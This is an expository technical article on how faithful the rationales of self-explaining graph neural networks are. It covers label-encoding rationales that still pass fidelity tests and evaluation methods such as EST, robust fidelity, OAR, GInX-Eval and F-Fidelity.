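Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and how to find Them*, prove that several self-explaining GNNs can reach the lowest possible loss with rationales that encode the label without explaining it. Their proof uses an anchor set, which contains one node for each class. All of these nodes appear in every graph, so their presence gives no information about the label. Commas and full stops in film reviews come close to meeting this condition, as do carbon and hydrogen atoms in molecules.

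The theorem has four assumptions:

- The input fully determines the label.
- An anchor set exists.
- The extractor is hard, meaning that it gives each node either full weight or one fixed low weight.
- The rationale contains at least one node.

Under these assumptions, an extractor can select the anchor node for the correct class, and a predictor can translate that node back into the class. Together they achieve the optimal true risk, the lowest average loss over the whole data distribution, including the penalties on the rationale. The result covers the models GSAT, LRI, CAL, GMT-lin and SMGNN. A single linear layer is enough for the predictor to decode the class.

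The proof for GSAT relies on its information penalty. Before weighting, this penalty is zero for a node kept with probability 0.7 and 0.36 for one that is always kept. A rationale must contain at least one node, so the minimum penalty is 0.36. The code reaches that minimum and makes no prediction errors, so no other solution can have a lower loss. A three-atom NO2 group would have a penalty of 1.07. The same conclusion holds for SMGNN, which penalises the share of nodes selected.

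A second theorem does not require the same single nodes to appear in every graph. The code can use small subgraphs instead, as long as each class has its own set and every graph contains at least one subgraph from the set for its label. If these subgraphs are no larger than the correct rationale, they give a loss at least as low as the correct rationale does.

Both theorems show only that solutions exist in which the rationale encodes the label without explaining it. Training may still find a solution that avoids this, and with a real GNN the extractor might be unable to infer the label. But the theorems mean that neither high accuracy nor low training loss can rule out such an encoding.

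### The coloured nodes

Azzolin and colleagues built an artificial dataset, RBGV, to make the failure visible. Each graph contains red and blue nodes connected at random, plus one green node and one violet node with no connections. The label is 1 if there are more blue nodes than red ones, and 0 otherwise. The green and violet nodes form an anchor set. The following extractor *e* and predictor *g* classify every graph correctly:

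$$e(G)=\begin{cases}\text{green} & \text{if red}\ge\text{blue}\\ \text{violet} & \text{if blue}>\text{red}\end{cases}\qquad g(S)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } S=\text{green}\\ 1 & \text{if } S=\text{violet}\\ 0.5 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The output of *g* is the probability of label 1. A user would see a green or violet node as the reason for every prediction, although the model decides by counting the red and blue nodes. A second model with the colours swapped, violet for label 0 and green for label 1, would be just as accurate, so two equally accurate models could give the same rationale for opposite answers.

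The size penalty also favours the code. In a graph with three red and two blue nodes, a rationale that explains the label needs two red nodes, because the two blue ones then can't outnumber them. With 40 red and 30 blue nodes, it needs 30 red ones. The code needs one node in both cases, so the incentive to use it grows with the amount of evidence an explanation needs.

### How the code passes standard tests

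The graph with three red and two blue nodes has label 0, and the model's rationale is the green node.

- Fid− runs the model on the green node alone. There are no red or blue nodes, zero is at least zero, and the extractor selects green again. The prediction is unchanged, so Fid− is a perfect 0.
- Fid+ removes the green node. The extractor can no longer send its signal, so the predictor outputs 0.5. The probability of label 0 falls from 1 to 0.5, and the green node looks necessary.
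- Deleting random edges from the complement changes nothing, because the model counts nodes.
- Replacing the complement with that of another graph with the same label also changes nothing if red nodes are still at least as numerous as blue ones.

The Fid+ result holds for label codes in general because the predictor depends on the code, so deleting the code will disrupt its prediction. Azzolin and colleagues conclude that necessity scores can't identify this failure, and adding Fid+ to Fid− doesn't help in the example. Fid− does better on graphs with label 1, where the violet node alone leaves red and blue tied at zero, so the model no longer predicts 1.

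To measure how often unfaithful rationales from real models pass these tests, one needs models whose rationales are known to be unfaithful. Someone who controls training can plant such rationales, usually with little or no loss of accuracy, and could use them to hide a model's use of a protected attribute. Azzolin and colleagues used such models as a benchmark for faithfulness scores. The planted rationales were the green or violet node in RBGV, background pixels in handwritten digits, hydrogen or carbon atoms in the mutagenicity dataset, and a comma or full stop in short review sentences. The three kinds of model were GSAT, SMGNN and DIR (which keeps a fixed share of the nodes).

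For each score, they counted a rationale as rejected if any of up to 50 permitted changes to the complement altered the prediction or made the model highly uncertain. For necessity scores, they counted it as rejected if a change to the rationale left the prediction the same. A reliable score should reject nearly all of these rationales, but several had rejection rates around zero:

- On RBGV, replacing the complement or deleting its edges could miss the planted rationales, as the worked example predicts. So could a score that randomly changes the mask weights.
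- On the review sentences, Fid− could miss them.
- On the molecules, Fid+ could miss them. Deleting every hydrogen or carbon atom changed the model's output by 69 to 79 percentage points on average, which counts as evidence of necessity.

### The Extension Sufficiency Test

Each of these scores allows only certain changes to the input, and a code can survive the changes it allows. Azzolin and colleagues propose testing everything between the rationale and the full graph. Their Extension Sufficiency Test (EST) is the largest change in the output over all these graphs:

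$$\mathrm{EST}(S,G)=\max_{S\subseteq G'\subseteq G} d\big(g(e(G)),\,g(e(G'))\big),$$

where *S* is the rationale and *d* measures the distance between two outputs. Each *G′* contains the whole rationale and any selection of the remaining nodes and edges. A value near 0 means that the prediction survives every such deletion.

In the coloured example, one of these graphs keeps the green, violet and two blue nodes and drops the three red ones. Blue then outnumbers red, so the extractor switches to violet and the output changes from 0 to 1. EST is therefore 1, the worst possible value, although Fid− was perfect. For a model with a faithful rationale of two red nodes, EST would be 0, because blue cannot outnumber red while those two nodes are kept.

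Taking the maximum is important here. If each red or blue node has an even chance of staying, blue gets a majority in only 6 of the 32 possible selections. The average over all 32 would be about 0.19, which might look like a fairly good score.

A full search is impossible for most graphs, so Azzolin and colleagues draw random subgraphs that contain the rationale, keeping each other node and edge with probability one half. Fifty draws almost always expose the code in the small example. But in a graph with 60 red and 20 blue nodes, the chance that a draw has a blue majority is only about 1.4 in a million, so fifty draws would find such a majority in fewer than one in ten thousand graphs. This probably explains much of EST's result on the benchmark. Wherever another score rejected almost no rationales, EST rejected at least about half. For GSAT on RBGV, EST's rejection rate rose to about 65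 per cent with a larger search, while the other scores' rates stayed at or below about 17 per cent.

In a large graph, random draws also almost never consist of the rationale alone. The violet node in a graph with 60 blue and 20 red nodes would therefore pass the random search, although it would fail the Fid− test. Always testing the rationale alone would fix this and requires only one extra run of the model.

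EST can also give false alarms. A molecule with half its atoms missing may be unlike anything in the training data, and the prediction may change for that reason alone. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk because they consider it worse to approve an unfaithful rationale than to reject a faithful one. To measure how often this happens, they tested models whose rationales contained all the evidence for the label, such as every red node in a graph with label 0. EST rejected 1 to 7 per cent of these rationales. The score that replaces the complement rejected 35 to 93 per cent, so it may have done better on the benchmark because it rejects too many rationales.

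The false-alarm check used large rationales, though, which limit how much a deletion can damage the input. EST might raise more false alarms on small rationales that are faithful but easily damaged by deletions.

EST can't detect irrelevant material in a rationale. The whole graph always has an EST of 0, because there is nothing outside it to delete. A rationale with two red nodes and a green one would also pass if the two red nodes were enough on their own. Like Fid−, EST therefore needs to be used with a measure of size. EST is also less demanding than strict sufficiency, because it considers only deletions.

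### Codes that appear in ordinary training

Azzolin and colleagues then trained the same three kinds of model with their normal losses and no planted rationales. The table shows some of the results, as the percentage of rationales each test rejected.

| Model and data | What the rationales contained | Accuracy | EST | Fid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT, digits | the digit and some background | 94.7 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
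| SMGNN, digits | background pixels | 86.8 | 99.5 | 68.9 |
| GSAT, molecules | single atoms | 80.6 | 64.5 | 50.7 |
| SMGNN, RBGV | green and violet nodes, or nothing | 98.9 | 86.8 | 54.1 |
| GSAT, RBGV | one red or one blue node | 100.0 | 59.3 | 12.0 |
| DIR, sentences | punctuation and common words | 82.5 | 49.5 | 37.8 |
| SMGNN, sentences | emotional words | 83.0 | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| GSAT, sentences | the whole sentence | 84.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

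The descriptions come from example rationales or individual training runs, while the percentages are averages over several runs. In one run on RBGV, SMGNN selected the green and violet nodes for label 0 and no nodes for label 1. The theorem excludes empty rationales, but the trained model used one to signal label 1, which incurred no size penalty. For the graphs with label 0 in that run, Fid− rejected none of the rationales and EST rejected 99 per cent.

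The contrast is clearest on the digits, where SMGNN's rationales failed EST in 99.5 per cent of cases, compared with 2.4 per cent for GSAT. GSAT also did better on a separate measure, the chance that a pixel from the true digit outranked a background pixel. This was 82.5 per cent for GSAT and 43.2 per cent for SMGNN, where random scores would give 50. Some of SMGNN's EST failures could still be false alarms, since its rationales left much of the digit open to deletion.

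The difference seems to come from the models' settings as well as their design. To encourage small rationales, Azzolin and colleagues multiplied SMGNN's penalties on the digits by 100, while GSAT kept its original settings. On the sentences, where SMGNN's penalties were unchanged, it picked out emotional words and EST rejected few of its rationales. Strong pressure for compactness therefore seems to be one cause of label encoding, as the theory suggests. Label encoding must have other causes too, because GSAT had high rejection rates on the molecules and on RBGV with its original settings.

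GSAT's rationales on RBGV are a less extreme failure. They consist of a single red node for label 0 and a single blue node for label 1, which are at least the right colours. But almost every graph contains both colours, so one red node can't show that red is in the majority. The model had to count the other nodes, which the rationale leaves out.

DIR is outside the theorem because it keeps a fixed share of the nodes instead of penalising size. When Azzolin and colleagues cut this share from 60 to 10 per cent on the sentences, accuracy fell by only about two points, although many of the remaining nodes were punctuation and common words. This could mean that a tenth of each sentence is enough to classify its sentiment, or that the extractor had already predicted the sentiment and encoded it in the selection.

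### Controlling the complement

Yu and colleagues try to prevent codes by checking what the extractor leaves behind. If it selects only "The", the complement still contains "tedious mess" and everything else a reader needs. They add a third network that tries to predict the label from the complement, and they train the extractor to make this network fail. The extra loss is

$$L_g=\max\{L_p-L_c+h,\;0\},$$

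where *L_p* is the prediction loss from the rationale, *L_c* is the loss from the complement, and *h* is the gap they want between the two. Suppose *h* is 0.4. With the first-word code, both networks predict well, with losses of perhaps 0.01 and 0.05, so the penalty is 0.36. If the extractor selects "tedious mess", the losses might be 0.11 and 0.69, and the penalty is 0.

Yu and colleagues prove that a sufficient, comprehensive and compact selection gives the lowest possible total loss, assuming such a selection exists. None exists for a long review that repeats its criticism over several paragraphs, because a short rationale can't include all the evidence. The extractor must then either exceed its length limit or leave some evidence in the unselected text.

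Azzolin and colleagues add that this method encourages the extractor to include anything that correlates with the label, whether or not the prediction needs it. An uninformative complement also does not rule out a code inside the rationale. For example, an extractor could select all the sentiment words, both praise and criticism, and add a comma if it judged the review negative. The complement would then contain little evidence, but the predictor could still rely on the comma. Azzolin and colleagues regard DIR's safeguard as similar, and DIR still produced degenerate rationales. They call this evidence preliminary, and DIR is a different method, so the result justifies caution but does not refute the approach.

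### Competing extractors for each class

*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) discourages an extractor from using a code for the label by training a second extractor that can copy the code. For the class "negative", the first extractor selects words from negative reviews, and the second is trained to select words from positive reviews that look as if they came from negative ones. A discriminator network is trained to tell the two selections apart. The first extractor is trained to help the discriminator and the second to fool it. The class "positive" has its own two extractors and discriminator.

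If the first extractor selects a comma, the second can do the same, because positive reviews contain commas too, and the discriminator can't tell the two classes apart. Suppose instead that the first extractor selects "tedious", which appears in 20 per cent of negative reviews and 2 per cent of positive ones. The second extractor can select it in at most 2 per cent of its reviews. If the classes are equally common, there is a 91 per cent chance that a selected "tedious" came from a negative review. The best strategy is therefore to select words that are more common in one class than in the other.

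Chang and colleagues prove this for a simplified case that ignores word order and treats words as independent once the class is known. The argument for copying punctuation doesn't seem to depend heavily on these assumptions. But the method has trouble when the evidence is a comparison, as in RBGV. A graph with three blue and two red nodes has label 1, and one with three blue and four red nodes has label 0. The second extractor can drop two of the four red nodes and produce the same selection as the first. The game penalises codes here, but it can't reward a genuine rationale, because the second extractor can copy any evidence for a majority by hiding part of the other side.

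Chang and colleagues designed their system to find the best evidence for any class the user names, including a wrong one. The resulting rationales are useful in the way a list of pros and cons is, but they don't show which evidence decided a particular prediction. Azzolin and colleagues also point out that the method scales poorly because it needs three players for every class, and that games of this kind are hard to balance in training.

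### A predictor that never learned the code

A selector can pass the label to a predictor through its choice of words only if the predictor learns to decode that choice. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) shows that training the two together allows the selector to encode predictions in this way. L2X trains its two networks together, so it is open to the same problem. The paper proposes instead to train the predictor to estimate the true label probabilities from any subset of the input. Because this predictor sees all kinds of subsets, it has no opportunity to learn, for example, that one extractor selects the first word to signal a particular label.

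Jethani and colleagues use this predictor in EVAL-X, which evaluates rationales from existing methods, and in REAL-X, which trains a new extractor. If "The" appeared in random subsets of both good and bad reviews during training, the predictor will give each class a probability of about 0.5, and the first-word code will score badly. They report that EVAL-X can detect encoded predictions and that REAL-X had advantages in numerical tests and in an evaluation by radiologists.

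This works well against codes made from words that carry no information by themselves, but less well against codes made from informative words. Suppose some reviews each contain one "lovely" and one "tedious", and whichever comes after "but" decides the verdict. An extractor could work out the verdict from the whole sentence, then select "tedious" for negative reviews and "lovely" for positive ones. If 80 per cent of the reviews containing "tedious" in the full dataset are negative, EVAL-X's predictor will give "negative" a probability of 0.8 when shown only that word. The selected word then looks like a good rationale, even though it leaves out the word order that decided the verdict.

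Azzolin and colleagues cite Hsia and colleagues (2024), who show that people can manipulate this kind of evaluation so that degenerate rationales pass. A high EVAL-X score also measures how the selected words relate to the true label, so, like L2X's second network, it doesn't show that the original model used those words.

### Defining encoding directly

The "lovely" and "tedious" example suggests a more general definition. A selection encodes the label if knowing which words the extractor chose helps to predict the label even after one knows what those words are. In symbols, encoding is present when

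$$I(Y;Z\mid X_S)>0,$$

where *Y* is the label, *Z* is the mask, *X_S* is the content of the selected words and *I* is mutual information. The word "tedious" alone gives "negative" a probability of 0.8, but the fact that this extractor selected it raises the probability to 1. The difference comes from the selection. With the first-word code, the content gives a probability of 0.5 and the selection again raises it to 1.

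Puli and colleagues developed a definition along these lines in 2024. Azzolin and colleagues describe the method as using two models. The first estimates the true label probabilities, as in the work of Jethani and colleagues. The second, which is new, estimates the mutual information between the mask and the label. The evaluation can then penalize the rationale for the information in the mask instead of ignoring it.

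This definition covers both blatant and subtle codes, which is a clear improvement on looking for punctuation. But the result depends on how well the two models estimate their quantities, and a weak model might fail to detect a complicated code.

Azzolin and colleagues also argue that the method doesn't transfer easily to graphs, because it trains on random subsets. Removing two blue nodes from a graph with three blue and two red ones leaves a red majority, but the training label is still blue. That label remains a valid target if the input indicates that nodes are missing, because the predictor can then estimate the label of the original graph. The objection holds for a GNN that receives only the smaller graph, without that information.

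### Shared networks and human annotations

Using one encoder for both the extractor and the predictor, as *FR* does, may make rationales less likely to encode the label without explaining it, but can't rule this out. GSAT shares most of its network between the two parts, and EST still rejected 64.5 per cent of GSAT's rationales on the molecular data.

Training the extractor to match human annotations should stop it from marking a comma as the reason for a bad review, but the model can still rely on features outside the rationale. Azzolin and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits whose corners had a colour that matched the label. They trained GSAT and SMGNN to give the digit itself as the rationale, and both models did so almost perfectly. When the researchers swapped the colours for those of other digits, accuracy dropped from about 100 per cent to 3.4 per cent for GSAT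 and 0.1 per cent for SMGNN, so both models depended heavily on the colours that their rationales left out. EST rejected about half of these rationales, while a test that deletes random edges rejected 16 per cent for GSAT and none for SMGNN.

These rationales are more dangerous than ones that select a comma or a background pixel, because users will suspect that something is wrong if punctuation is given as the reason for a verdict but have no reason to look further when they see the digit.

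### The causal story behind a highlight

Jacovi and Goldberg argued in 2021 that people attach a causal story to highlighted words, and that a highlight can mislead them even when it is faithful in a technical sense. Someone who sees "tedious mess" highlighted beside the label "negative" will assume that the model found these words, judged them to be evidence, and chose the label because of them.

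In a model that encodes the label, the extractor first determines the label from the full review and then picks words that signal it to the predictor. The predictor did receive only "tedious mess", but the reader is wrong to conclude that those words led to the verdict. This is a strong objection to treating a self-explaining model's rationale as the reason for its prediction without further tests.

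## What if the model has never seen inputs as small as the rationale?

Fid+ and Fid− compare a model's prediction on a whole input with its prediction on an input that has parts missing. Developers usually train models on whole inputs, so a change in the prediction can have two causes. The deletion may have removed evidence that the model used, or it may have left an input so unlike the training data that the prediction means little. Researchers call the second problem distribution shift and the unfamiliar inputs out-of-distribution.

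The mutagenicity dataset contains an extreme case, where the rationale is the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds of an NO2 group, a tiny part of an average molecule. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* reports scores for two rationales for one molecule: the known correct pattern and a deliberately wrong subgraph that is ten edits away from it and contains no information about the label.

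| Rationale | Fid+ | Fid− | Fid_Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct pattern | 0.619 | 0.627 | −0.008 |
| Wrong subgraph | 0.697 | −0.030 | 0.727 |

All three scores rank the wrong subgraph higher. Most of the gap in Fid_Δ comes from Fid−, because the model loses most of its confidence when it is given the correct pattern alone.

Splitting Fid− into two parts shows how this can happen. Let *m(S)* be the average probability that the model gives to the predicted class across real molecules that contain the rationale *S*. Then

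$$\mathrm{Fid}^{-} = \underbrace{f(G)-m(S)}_{\text{information left out}} \;+\; \underbrace{m(S)-f(S)}_{\text{effect of isolation}}.$$

Suppose the model gives "mutagenic" a probability of 0.90 for the whole molecule, 0.88 on average for molecules containing NO2, and 0.27 for NO2 alone. Fid− is 0.63 (0.90 − 0.27), but only 0.02 of that (0.90 − 0.88) reflects missing information. A rationale that omitted most of the evidence could have the same Fid−.

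An isolated NO2 group is literally not sufficient if the model does not give it the same class as the whole molecule. But the user asked why the model classified the whole molecule as it did, and the model's behaviour on two-bond inputs may never have affected a real prediction.

Distribution shift can also make a bad rationale look good. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis*, describe a GNN that classifies a molecule containing a mutagenic NH2 group as mutagenic. Given only a harmless carbon–chlorine fragment of this molecule, the GNN still predicts "mutagenic". The fragment therefore passes the sufficiency test, although it contains none of the evidence.

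### When the rationale is not a valid input

For some data, the rationale alone is not the kind of input the model is meant to classify. Varbella, Amara and colleagues (2024) simulated failures in electrical grids for *PowerGraph*. Nodes are the points where power enters or leaves the grid, and edges are the lines and transformers that connect them. A GNN predicts whether an initial outage will cause more lines to fail and leave some demand unmet. The reference rationale contains only the lines that fail after the initial outage.

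The smallest of the four grids has 38 lines, and an average of 2.4 and a maximum of eight fail in this way. A sufficiency test would keep only those few lines, which would not form a working power grid. This may be why Varbella and colleagues report only Fid+ in their main comparison of faithfulness. Fid+ causes a milder shift here, because removing eight lines leaves 30, and the training graphs already lack the lines lost in the initial outage.

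Even so, the results are hard to interpret. Explainers that use the model's gradients had the best Fid+ scores, but the explanations from two of them, Saliency and Integrated Gradients, contained none of the lines that failed. The GNN may have relied on other lines, as Varbella and colleagues suggest, or deleting those lines may have produced grids the GNN could not handle. Fid+ alone can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

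*GInX-Eval* separates the effect of distribution shift from that of lost information by deleting irrelevant edges first on an artificial dataset. Each graph's label depends on whether it contains a house-shaped pattern or a grid pattern. The "inverse" baseline ranks the edges of this pattern last, so deleting its top-ranked edges should not reduce accuracy, but the GNN's accuracy fell. After further training on the reduced graphs, the GNN kept its accuracy, so the original fall was due to distribution shift, not to lost information.

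In a less clear result from the same paper, the inverse baseline ranked first on a dataset of handwritten digits when the score kept only the rationale. But the correct edges make up about 24 per cent of those graphs, so the inverse baseline kept roughly the other 76 per cent, while real explainers kept only ten edges. It may have ranked first mostly because it kept more edges.

### A definition that never isolates the rationale

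*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* starts from a definition of a good explanation that uses only real graphs. In simplified notation, a method that selects a subgraph *S* for each graph gives a good explanation if

$$I(\hat Y;\,G\mid S\subseteq G)\le \zeta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\,|S|\le s,$$

where *Ŷ* is the model's prediction, *I* is mutual information averaged over the selected subgraphs, ζ is a small tolerance and *s* is a limit on the average number of edges. To apply the first condition, one would collect all the real graphs that contain *S*. Within this group, the rest of the graph should reveal almost nothing more about the prediction.

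Suppose the model is certain about every molecule and classifies 99 per cent of those containing NO2 as mutagenic. The rest of the molecule can then add at most 0.056 nats of information about the prediction. If the model classifies only 70 per cent of them as mutagenic, the rest matters much more, and the limit rises to 0.611 nats. Both limits can be calculated without running the model on NO2 alone.

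Calculating this quantity requires the full distribution of graphs, which nobody has for real molecules. Researchers therefore need a substitute, which the paper calls "well-behaved" if it always ranks explanation methods in the same order as the definition. The paper proves that Fid_Δ is well-behaved in one idealised setting, where the edges are independent, the classifier is perfect and every possible graph can occur, so no input is out-of-distribution.

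The paper also gives an example in which Fid_Δ fails. It uses random graphs of 100 nodes in which each possible edge is present with probability 0.5, so a typical graph has about 2,475 edges. Some of the graphs also contain a ring through all 100 nodes. The label is 1 if a graph has the ring and at least 1,250 edges, and a classifier follows this rule exactly. Almost every graph in the data has enough edges, so the ring is a near-perfect explanation of label 1. But the ring alone has only 100 edges, so the classifier gives it label 0. For a graph with label 1, Fid+ and Fid− are therefore both 1, and Fid_Δ is 0.

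The paper compares this with a method that returns more than 1,250 random edges, and says the random method gets a higher Fid_Δ when most graphs contain the ring. That doesn't seem to follow from its definitions. A random split almost certainly breaks the ring, so the classifier gives label 0 to both parts, and the random method gets the same three scores as the ring. A tie still proves the point, since a nearly perfect explanation and a useless one should not score the same. The formal claim concerns Fid_Δ. For Fid+ and Fid− separately, the paper relies on a general argument and experiments.

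### Robust fidelity: deleting only a little

The paper solves this by deleting so little that the input still resembles the training data, and doing so many times. The procedure for one graph is as follows.

1. Choose α₁, the share of the rationale's edges to delete, and α₂, the share of the complement's edges to keep. The paper uses 0.1 and 0.9.
2. For necessity, delete each edge of the rationale with probability α₁ and leave the complement intact. Run the model and record the fall in probability.
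3. For sufficiency, keep the whole rationale and keep each edge of the complement with probability α₂. Run the model and record the fall again.
4. Repeat both steps, 50 times by default, and average the results.

If *E*_α(*H*) is a random sample that includes each edge of *H* with probability α, the two scores are

$$\mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_1,+}=\mathbb{E}\big[f(G)-f(G\setminus E_{\alpha_1}(S))\big], \qquad \mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_2,-}=\mathbb{E}\big[f(G)-f(S\cup E_{\alpha_2}(G\setminus S))\big].$$

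Setting α₁ to 1 and α₂ to 0 gives the ordinary Fid+ and Fid−. Setting α₁ to 0 and α₂ to 1 deletes nothing, so both scores are always zero. Choosing α₁ and α₂ therefore means balancing how familiar the input is to the model against how informative the test is.

The robust scores are on a different scale from the ordinary ones. If breaking any of the four rationale bonds in the 20-bond molecule lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.30, the ordinary Fid+ is 0.60. With α₁ at 0.1, all four bonds survive in 66 per cent of the samples, so the robust Fid+ is only 0.21. Some versions delete a fixed number of edges instead of deciding at random whether to delete each one. For this rationale, that number would be 0.4, rounded down to zero, so the score would be zero for any model.

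The paper tests the robust scores on rationales of known quality, made by removing edges from the correct pattern and adding irrelevant ones. It reports the rank correlation between each score and the rationale's distance from the correct pattern. The correlation would be −1 for a perfect necessity score and 1 for a perfect sufficiency score. GCN and GIN are two common kinds of GNN.

| Model and dataset | Fid+ | Robust Fid+ | Fid− | Robust Fid− |
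|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 | −0.210 | 0.990 |
| GCN, mutagenicity | −0.190 | −1.000 | −0.276 | 1.000 |
| GIN, mutagenicity | −1.000 | −1.000 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.000 | 1.000 | −1.000 | −0.993 |

The robust scores were almost perfect in seven of the eight combinations tested. The exception was Tree-Grid with the GIN, where every score ranked the rationales in almost exactly the wrong order. The paper suggests that this GIN may generalise poorly on that task. On the mutagenicity data, the ordinary scores were nearly useless for the GCN but worked well for the GIN, so the effect of distribution shift depends on the model as well as the data.

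The test compares only rationales with the same proportion of irrelevant edges added, so the almost perfect correlations are less impressive than they look. They show that the robust scores get worse as correct edges are removed, but not that the scores get worse as irrelevant edges are added. The paper acknowledges that the whole graph still gets the best possible score. The test also assumes that an accurate model uses the known pattern, which is less certain for the mutagenicity models because they classify only about 82 per cent of test molecules correctly.

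For the molecule at the start of this section, the robust scores do rank the correct pattern higher, with 0.092 against 0.056 for necessity and 0.303 against 0.352 for sufficiency, where lower is better. But the correct pattern's robust Fid− is still surprisingly poor. The model's predicted probability falls by 0.303 when about a tenth of the other bonds are removed, even though the pattern is intact. Either the model uses those bonds too, or even this light deletion makes its output unreliable.

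Of the α₁ and α₂ values the paper tested, the robust scores worked best with those that deleted least. On Tree-Cycles, the necessity correlation had the wrong sign once α₁ exceeded about 0.2. Choosing α₁ and α₂ this way requires known rationales, which most datasets lack. The paper also plots graphs from another artificial dataset, each reduced to two numbers. The isolated rationales and complements lay apart from the original graphs, while the lightly thinned graphs overlapped with them. On a new dataset, a researcher could use a similar plot to find the heaviest deletion that still leaves inputs familiar to the model.

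The robust version of Fid_Δ also has a proof, which assumes that the model becomes less reliable as an input gets further from the typical graphs, by a factor of (1/(*d*+1))^δ at a distance of *d* edges. With δ at 0.5, the model would agree with the best possible classifier 71 per cent of the time at one edge and 22 per cent at 20 edges. The experiments are stronger evidence than the proof, because the proof covers only methods that return the entire correct pattern or nothing, and it shows that a lower bound on the score, rather than the score itself, rises with quality.

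Robust fidelity leaves the model unchanged and needs only its outputs. In the paper's timings, scoring the correct rationales on the mutagenicity data took 302 seconds, compared with 57 seconds for the ordinary scores.

### Changing or rebuilding the complement

OAR, the method that Fang and colleagues propose, also perturbs the complement, but gives more weight to the results that look familiar. It first trains an autoencoder on the dataset, a network that compresses graphs and reconstructs them. The autoencoder reconstructs ordinary graphs well and strange ones badly. OAR then fixes the rationale, randomly adds and deletes edges elsewhere, and runs the model on each new graph. Its score compares the original prediction with a weighted average:

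$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,f(G'_i)}{\sum_i w_i}-f(G),$$

where *G′ᵢ* is a perturbed graph and the weight *wᵢ* is higher if its reconstruction error is lower. A score near zero is good.

Suppose a model's original prediction for a molecule is 0.90, and three perturbed versions get probabilities of 0.88, 0.85 and 0.20. The third has a broken carbon ring. With equal weights the average is 0.64, but with weights of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.83. Giving the broken molecule little weight is right if its probability is low only because it is unlike the training data. But if breaking the ring removed evidence that the prediction depended on, the weighting hides a failure of sufficiency.

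Fang and colleagues ranked six explainers by recall, the share of the correct edges each one found. They then counted how many of the 15 pairs of explainers each score put in the same order as recall did. On the mutagenicity data, OAR matched recall on all 15 pairs and an ordinary removal score matched it on 11. On the digit graphs, OAR matched it on 14 and the removal score on only five, fewer than expected from guessing.

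Training the autoencoder took 93.7 per cent of OAR's running time on the digit graphs. Fang and colleagues therefore also offer SimOAR, which drops the autoencoder and limits each perturbation to a small share of the edges. It agreed with recall on 12 of the 15 pairs for the mutagenicity data and 14 for the digits. SimOAR is very close to the robust version of Fid−, which another research group developed independently. Fang and colleagues recommend SimOAR over OAR because it is faster and users don't have to trust a second opaque network.

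Another approach is to train a generative model on the dataset and use it to build a complete new graph around the rationale. The original GNN then classifies this in-distribution proxy. Fang and colleagues object that the generator also reproduces accidental patterns in the data. In the mutagenicity dataset, they say, molecules with the harmless chlorine group always contain NH2 as well. The generator will tend to add NH2 to a chlorine fragment, the GNN will predict "mutagenic", and chlorine will appear to be the cause. In their tests, a score of this kind agreed with recall on ten of the 15 pairs for the mutagenicity data and on only three for the digits.

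The information-theoretic definition has the same weakness. If every molecule with chlorine also has NH2, knowing that a molecule contains chlorine is enough to predict the GNN's answer, so chlorine meets the definition. Using only real data keeps the inputs familiar to the model, but makes it harder to distinguish features the model uses from those that merely occur alongside them. Perturbing the complement is more informative here because some perturbed molecules will lose their NH2 but keep the chlorine.

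### Retraining on the reduced inputs

Researchers can change the training data instead of keeping inputs close to it. RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), which Hooker and colleagues introduced for images in 2019, deletes from every image the parts that an explainer ranks highest. It then trains a new model on the reduced images and measures its accuracy. The new model was trained on images with missing parts, so if it does badly, those parts must have contained information that the rest of the image lacks.

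However, the pattern of deletions can leak the label. If an explainer correctly marks a bird and ROAR blacks it out, the new model can learn to recognise birds from the shape of the hole. Its accuracy then stays high, so a good explainer gets a bad score. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, add that ROAR takes a lot of compute because it retrains a model for each explainer.

*GInX-Eval* adapts this idea to graphs. It deletes the top 10 per cent of edges, then the top 20 per cent, and so on, and fine-tunes the trained GNN at each level, meaning that it continues the training on the reduced graphs. The GInX score at level *t* is one minus the accuracy on equally reduced test graphs. A second score, EdgeRank, rewards explainers whose most damaging deletions come early:

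$$\mathrm{EdgeRank}=\sum_{t=0,\,0.1,\,\ldots,\,0.8}(1-t)\,\big[\mathrm{GInX}(t+0.1)-\mathrm{GInX}(t)\big].$$

If accuracy falls by 0.30 in total, EdgeRank is 0.30 when the whole fall comes from the first tenth of the edges, and 0.06 when it comes at the last step.

On the artificial house-and-grid dataset, GInX-Eval separated the baselines well. Accuracy fell sharply when the correct edges were deleted, started to fall later with random deletions, and did not fall with the inverse baseline. On the real datasets, the paper reports that several well-known explainers, including PGExplainer, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, did no better than random selection. But on every dataset except one, random deletions reduced accuracy about as much as deleting the correct edges, so failing to beat random selection there is only weak evidence against an explainer.

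Redundancy probably explains much of this. With a random half of the edges removed, the fine-tuned GNN still classified about 85 per cent of the mutagenicity graphs correctly. According to the paper, when informative edges are correlated, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

### Fine-tuning once with random masks

F-Fidelity avoids a separate model for each explainer. Zheng and colleagues fine-tune one copy of the model on inputs from which they have randomly deleted up to a share β of the elements, such as pixels or words. The masks don't depend on any explainer, so they can't leak the label through its choices. Zheng and colleagues then apply a version of robust fidelity to this copy and never delete more than the copy saw in training:

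$$\alpha^{+}=\min\!\Big(\alpha^{+}_{\mathrm{orig}},\,\frac{\beta N}{|S|}\Big),\qquad \alpha^{-}=\min\!\Big(\alpha^{-}_{\mathrm{orig}},\,\frac{\beta N}{N-|S|}\Big),$$

where *N* is the number of elements in the input, and α⁺ and α⁻ are the shares to delete from the rationale and the complement.

Robust fidelity deletes a fixed percentage of a part of the input, which can still be a large deletion if the part is large. The cap limits this. In a 100-word review with a 40-word rationale, deleting half of the rationale would remove 20 words. If β is 0.1, the cap reduces this to 10 words.

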